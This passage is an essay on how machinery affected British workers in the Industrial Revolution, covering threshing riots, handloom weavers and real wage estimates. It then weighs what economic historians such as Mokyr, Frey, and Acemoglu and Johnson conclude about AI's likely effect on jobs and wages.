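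Caprettini and Voth come closest to measuring technological unemployment, using parishes' returns to the Poor Law commission in the 1830s. They report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These numbers probably describe the rise in unemployment between summer and winter, because the average they give for winter alone is 12.8 per cent. Machines made no difference to summer unemployment. The gap of about two percentage points is modest, but the returns came after rioters had destroyed many of the machines, and they leave out men who still had some winter work but less than before.

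The labourers soon lost their wage gains, but in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until about 1840. Hobsbawm thought this was perhaps the most effective machine-breaking of all, although he could not determine how much of the effect was due to the rioters. Many farmers had little enthusiasm for the machines either, and some left them out in the open for the crowd to destroy.

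### Handloom weavers

Cotton weavers gained from mechanisation at first. Robert Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* begins with the spread of factory spinning in the 1780s, which put hand spinners out of work but gave weavers plenty of cheap yarn. Nobody could yet weave it by machine at a profit, so merchants needed many more handloom weavers and paid them more. People later called these years the weavers' golden age.

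Allen argues that high wages in the golden age helped bring it to an end, because the more a weaver earned, the more an employer could save by replacing him. Inventors could therefore sell a fairly inefficient power loom, which cost less to develop than a good one. If weavers' wages had stayed low, inventors would have had to wait longer to sell power looms. As the looms spread, the price of cloth fell, and handloom weavers, whose skill was of little use in any other trade, sank into poverty and unemployment.

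Slumps in trade, as well as machines, pushed down weavers' pay. Griffin describes a strike by weavers around Manchester that won a 20 per cent rise, most or all of which they lost when trade stagnated in late 1810, before power looms were common. But the long decline in pay lasted longer than any single slump. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, observe that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain. They think textile workers' experience probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery.

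Mokyr and colleagues, citing research by John Lyons, describe the weavers' transition as "by and large a one-generation affair", which could be the rest of a working life for people already in the trade. The weavers were worse placed than the bootmakers later in the century, because the boom had drawn extra people into weaving shortly before the power loom arrived. In earlier work, Vickers and Ziebarth suggested that men whose skills had lost their value turned to crime more often.

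A count of the unemployed would miss much of this harm. If the price for weaving a piece of cloth falls by half, a weaver with no savings and no other trade cannot afford to stop. He may work longer hours to make up some of the difference, so he is not counted as unemployed even though he is much poorer. In a country with little support for people out of work, a machine can do most of its damage by lowering pay.

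### Wages and living standards

Weavers were only one group, and factory workers' pay was rising. The best-known estimates for manual workers as a whole are Charles Feinstein's. Mokyr and colleagues report that, on these estimates, real wages hardly rose before 1815 and in the mid-1850s were still less than 30 per cent above their 1780s level, a rise of under 0.4 per cent a year. *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein 1998) also adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. After these corrections, the standard of living of the average working-class family had improved by less than 15 per cent.

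Other scholars have been more optimistic. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that blue-collar workers' real wages doubled between 1819 and 1851, according to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*. Gregory Clark has argued that wages grew faster than output per head. Much of the disagreement is about prices, because estimates of real wages depend on the cost-of-living index used. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen built a new index from what he judged the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and his results were close to Feinstein's. The pessimists currently have the stronger case, though these estimates are reconstructed from patchy records.

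Slow wage growth would be unsurprising if the economy had also grown slowly. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared the two. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as it was ending. Allen's annual growth rates show that the worst stretch was the first three decades of the nineteenth century:

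| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Most of the difference went to the owners of capital. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20 per cent to more than 40. In Allen's model, new technology made capital more valuable and so raised profits. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to keep up with output. If Allen is right, such savings took about half a century to make up the workers' losses, though Ricardo had expected them to do so "soon".

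The model has no unemployment, so workers lose only through lower pay, as in Wicksell's theory, and it fits British wages fairly well. A historian could therefore accept everything Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth write about unemployment and still think that workers did badly out of the Industrial Revolution for two generations. Working conditions added to the harm. The 2015 paper cites an earlier review by Voth, who concluded that workers got their modest gains by 1850 in exchange for longer and harder hours in more dangerous and unhealthy workplaces.

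How much of this the machines caused is less certain. Bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain all kept food expensive. Allen leaves them out because his model can reproduce the pattern without them, but that doesn't prove they were unimportant. Mokyr puts more weight on population. In an interview recorded in February 2026, Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), he pointed out that high birth rates left British workers with many more children to feed. On that account, wages might have fallen without the new technology, so holding them steady was an achievement.

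Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, placed himself between the optimists and the pessimists. He said that some groups clearly gained and others clearly lost, but that overall living standards in 1840 were probably "not much better than they were in 1760". He thought it far from obvious that the Industrial Revolution had been good for the people who lived through it, though it was "very good for their grandchildren".

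## What historians conclude about AI

Mokyr has not changed his answer. In *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, an interview Aventine published in November 2025, he recalled the paper from ten years earlier and said that "the answer is basically: No". Other historians of industrialisation see the same history as a warning.

### Mokyr since the Nobel prize

His first reason was that rich countries are running short of workers. Their populations are ageing, people work far fewer hours over a lifetime than they did a century ago, and the growth in women's employment, which filled the gap for thirty or forty years, has ended. His second was that new kinds of work keep appearing. His grandmother would not have known in 1910 what a video game designer or a cyber security expert was, and he argued that people in 2100 will have jobs nobody can now imagine.

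If Mokyr is right about the labour shortage, this time is different in a reassuring way, because Britain's population was young and growing fast during the Industrial Revolution. But in most ageing countries the working-age population shrinks by less than 1 per cent a year. If AI raised output per worker much faster than that, and people did not buy correspondingly more, there would be a surplus of workers instead. A shortage in one occupation, such as nursing, also does little for people who lose their jobs in another, such as a 55-year-old translator.

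Mokyr worries more about institutions. In an October 2025 Marketplace interview, *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*, he said that past major technological changes were slow enough for labour relations and the organisation of work to adjust. If change is very quick, institutions fall behind and "societies could be in trouble". He accepted that some people always lose, and recommended training that makes it easier to switch tasks. His Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), compared institutions to species, which can adapt to a changing environment unless it changes too fast.

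He repeated the concern in November 2026, in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t*. He thought that investment in AI was "something of a speculative bubble" and feared for the institutions around the technology, including the competition that restrains dominant firms. Yet he wanted innovation to go faster, because ageing and climate change are urgent problems. That advice makes sense only if slower progress would be more dangerous than institutions that lag behind. The history of spinning or weaving can't show whether that is true today. His "no" concerns the number of jobs and doesn't rule out considerable turmoil.

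### Lessons that are "almost completely useless"

In December 2025, a few days before he received the prize, Mokyr made a remark that seems to undercut all this. He was discussing technology and growth on film with Sylvia Schwaag Serger, a fellow economic historian who heads the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA). According to IVA's *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!* (2025), he said that life today is so radically different from the past on every dimension that the "lessons of history are almost completely useless".

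Mokyr can't have meant this literally. The day before, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he had drawn on history to discuss AI, saying that people take a while to recognise how revolutionary an invention is. He had bought an early IBM computer as a word processor and never expected to watch films on one. The day after, in his Nobel lecture, he predicted that innovation would continue if "the patterns of the past hold up".

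The remark weakens one of his two reasons, even if it is an exaggeration. The labour shortage is a fact about the present, so the remark doesn't affect it. But he expects new work because it appeared in the past, and that inference becomes less reliable the more the present differs from the past. The same problem weakens predictions, based on the handloom weavers, that AI will impoverish a generation. Historians on both sides do better when they explain why something happened and then check whether the same causes are at work now.

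### Which past, and how fast

Schneider calls the hand spinners "a cautionary tale for the future of employment". He names Mokyr among the scholars who doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale, long-term unemployment, and describes their optimism as misleading. Women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, and Schneider thinks the loss of hand spinning was probably an important reason.

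Optimists often cite the 1960s, when similar fears came and went without an obvious rise in unemployment. Schneider and Vipond argue that the Industrial Revolution is a better comparison. Its machines replaced human muscle and dexterity on a large scale, whereas the digital technologies of recent decades mostly helped people do their work. AI developers now aim to replace human thinking, which would again replace something most jobs require. Schneider and Vipond add that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the previous few decades could not have predicted the next hundred years. But their case depends on the developers succeeding. Economists have to predict what AI will be able to do before they can choose a past episode to compare it with, and they cannot make that prediction from history.

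Vipond's research is more comforting, but she doesn't treat it as a forecast. According to Platypus Economics, the slow adjustment that protected older bootmakers may be much harder if AI moves faster. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An occupation that halves in five years shrinks by about 13 per cent a year, roughly five times as fast as people with forty-year careers retire or die.

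Employers could still make much of that cut without dismissing anyone, because entry-level workers are promoted out of their jobs quickly. The cut would then hurt new entrants. Young men who avoided bootmaking had other trades to choose from, but entrants would have fewer alternatives if many occupations stopped recruiting at once.

Technology may also spread more slowly than its makers expect. According to a feature published by the IMF (2025), AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but history suggests that its full economic impact will take time. The evidence on speed is mixed so far. People have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* But an office that buys a chatbot in an afternoon can take years to reorganise its work around it, and that reorganisation determines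 how many people the office employs.

### Resistance and bargaining power

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, is best known for a 2013 estimate with Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk of computerisation within a decade or two. In *The Technology Trap*, Frey (2019) examines what happens to people before the long-run benefits of technology arrive. He distinguishes technologies that make workers more productive from those that replace them. According to a review of the book for the LSE, the harm from a "short run" adjustment to technologies that replace workers can last a lifetime.

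Frey's title refers to a political trap he fears, in which people who lose for that long block new technology and so make society poorer, as FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* explains. In an interview at Davos for the World Economic Forum (2026), he said that the benefits of the factory system took around seven decades to reach most people in Britain. Few of them could vote, so they "voted with sticks and stones". He thinks democracy can help societies correct course sooner. His example is the United States in the late nineteenth century, where public anger at monopolies and corruption led to a professional civil service and antitrust law, though this still took decades.

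Votes could also make resistance more effective than it was in the 1810s, when soldiers suppressed the Luddites. Many workers might support it. Susskind (2025) reported in a lecture that 30 per cent of American workers thought a machine was likely to take over their job in their lifetime. The British record offers little evidence on whether they would vote against the technology or for compensation, because the rioters had no such choice.

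Frey also expects losses that unemployment figures would not show. When satellite navigation made knowledge of a city's streets less valuable, anyone with a driving licence could compete with taxi drivers. AI may do the same to office work. An accountant in New York earns about ten times as much as one in Manila, and if AI narrows the difference in what they can do, some of the work will move to Manila. He thinks many knowledge workers are unprepared for the loss of status.

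The gains that might compensate displaced workers are also uncertain. In a November 2026 interview reported in Partridge's *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026), Frey again argued that new technology does not necessarily raise productivity. He had said at Davos that most growth comes from new industries. If people had only automated existing work since 1800, they would have cheap cloth and productive farms but no aeroplanes or antibiotics. Firms that use AI only to cut costs could therefore displace workers without creating much new wealth.

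Acemoglu and Johnson make the distribution of power central to their account. Like Wicksell, they start from what one more worker would add to output. A machine can reduce that amount, and with it the demand for labour, while raising average output per worker. Wages recover if the technology creates new tasks for people or expands related industries, as mechanised spinning did for weavers. When weaving was mechanised in turn, there was no comparable industry to employ the weavers. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of their research, reports that handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806 but 25 per cent less by 1820, when they still outnumbered factory workers two to one.

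Acemoglu and Johnson hold that workers benefit from new technology only if it creates new tasks and they can push for a share of the gains. British workers once had little power to do so, because fewer than 10 per cent of men could vote before 1832 and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. Acemoglu and Johnson apply the same two conditions to AI, and warn that employers may also use it to watch workers more closely.

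The condition about tasks has better support than the one about power. By Allen's figures, real wages were already growing between 1830 and 1860, but Parliament did not extend the vote to large numbers of working men until 1867. Growing demand for labour seems to have caused much of the wage growth. Strikes give workers bargaining power only if their employers need them, so workers whom AI can replace would lose that form of power. They would keep their votes, which suggests that political rights may matter more this time than trade unions do.

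### Whether AI could do the new work

Mokyr's second reason is that technology creates jobs nobody foresaw. In the past, a new task went to a person almost by default. The telegraph needed operators because no machine could read a message and send it, and engineers would have had to design one. An AI model can attempt a task that did not exist last year if someone describes it in writing. According to Schneider and Vipond, people who fear permanent technological unemployment mainly argue that machines will do both the new work and the old.

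The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) recounts a version of this argument developed by the economist Philip Trammell. He accepts that AI will bring a great variety of new goods, but these may need no human workers, as with a concert without human performers. Ricardo had already concluded in an 1821 letter, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

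As of late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Mokyr's examples of new work, video game design and cyber security, largely involve working with software, so AI can already do part of these jobs. Workers in these jobs may still gain for a time if AI takes over one task and leaves humans more work on the next. Handloom weavers gained from cheap yarn in this way until the power loom worked well enough to replace them.

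Radiologists have fared better than forecasters expected. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. The Chicago Booth Review article reports that regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that the United States is short of radiologists, partly because its population is ageing. It cites the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who offer the explanation that most jobs are bundles of tasks one person has to perform together. Besides reading the scan, a radiologist checks it against the patient's history, judges how urgent it is and takes responsibility for the report.

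This supports Mokyr for now, but the argument depends on limits that AI developers are trying to remove. It is strongest for work that needs a body, a legally responsible person or someone whose company the customer wants. New work of those kinds could last even if models become much more capable. New work done on a computer isn't protected in this way, and the fact that people did such work after earlier inventions is weak evidence that they will do it after AI.

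Even if new jobs appear as quickly as they did in the Industrial Revolution, they could come too late for today's workers. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new tasks were not widespread in Britain until after about 1850, some seventy years after factories began to replace hand spinners.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gave Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth another reason to expect that most people would keep a useful task, even if machines were better at everything. In that case, people have a comparative advantage in the tasks where they are least far behind. Suppose a person can write one report or make two care visits in an hour, while a machine can write 100 reports or make 20 visits. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to make one visit it could write five reports, while the person could write only half a report in the time they take to make one. If machine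 time is limited, it makes sense to use the machine for reports and leave visits to people.

Nobody will pay a human visitor more than it costs to rent a machine that can make an equally good visit.

| | Machine rents for $5 an hour | Machine rents for $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a report by machine | $0.05 | $1 |
| Cost of a visit by machine | $0.25 | $5 |
| Most a person can earn per hour from reports | $0.05 | $1 |
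| Most a person can earn per hour from visits | $0.50 | $10 |

In both columns the person should make visits, as the principle implies. The principle doesn't guarantee that this useful task pays a living wage. Visits pay at most 50 cents an hour when machines are plentiful and rent for $5 an hour, and up to $10 when machines are scarce and rent for $100.

Optimists reply that machine time will stay scarce because chips and electricity are limited. If AI is very productive, they argue, firms will find valuable uses for every hour of machine time and bid up its price. They may be right, but a high price would also encourage firms to build more machines. Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), an interview with the economist Anton Korinek, considers an economy in which intelligence can be copied like software and labour is no longer the main bottleneck.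 The price of renting a machine would then tend towards the cost of making and running it. Wages would hold up only if demand for machine time stayed ahead of supply for decades.

Human attention stays scarce when patients want a visit from a person, because a machine's visit is not an equal substitute. The machine's cost then doesn't limit what the person can earn. Frey expects some of the wealth from new industries to be spent on in-person services like these. Nobody knows how large that demand would be, and pay could still fall if displaced office workers crowded into the same few jobs, as people once crowded into handloom weaving.

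Horses are the usual counterexample to the argument that comparative advantage will protect workers. They still had a comparative advantage after tractors and lorries arrived, since a horse could always pull something while an engine did more valuable work. But once engines were cheap, most horses' work was worth less than the cost of their feed and stabling, so their owners stopped breeding them. Cheaper goods would help people on low wages only if they included food and housing, which need land and energy that machine owners may also want.

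The comparison between workers and horses holds for wages but not for most other things. Horses owned no property, could not vote, and could not do work that depends on conversation. People can live on income from property or vote for a share of what machines produce. The comparison is therefore a reason to care about who owns the machines and how governments distribute the proceeds, but it is a poor basis for predicting that machines will replace people as they replaced horses.

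### The labour market in late 2026

Mass unemployment has not arrived. In November 2026 Chicago Booth Review reported that AI was already changing work without eliminating whole occupations. The same article quotes Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

This fits Mokyr's view, but the early years of a serious displacement could look similar, and the five years in Amodei's forecast have not yet passed. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would not settle the question either, because the total would depend on what companies chose to blame. It would also leave out people who were never hired, and the craft of bootmaking shrank mainly through reduced hiring.

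A low national unemployment rate can hide local or occupational losses, and a translator who has lost half her clients still counts as employed. Better evidence would come from earnings and hours in the occupations most exposed to AI, and from the jobs young people find when those occupations stop recruiting. If the investment boom ends in a recession, even this evidence will be hard to interpret. Economists would then have to separate job losses caused by machines from those caused by the recession, the problem that divided Clague and Lonigan in the 1930s, and might have to wait for the recovery to do so.
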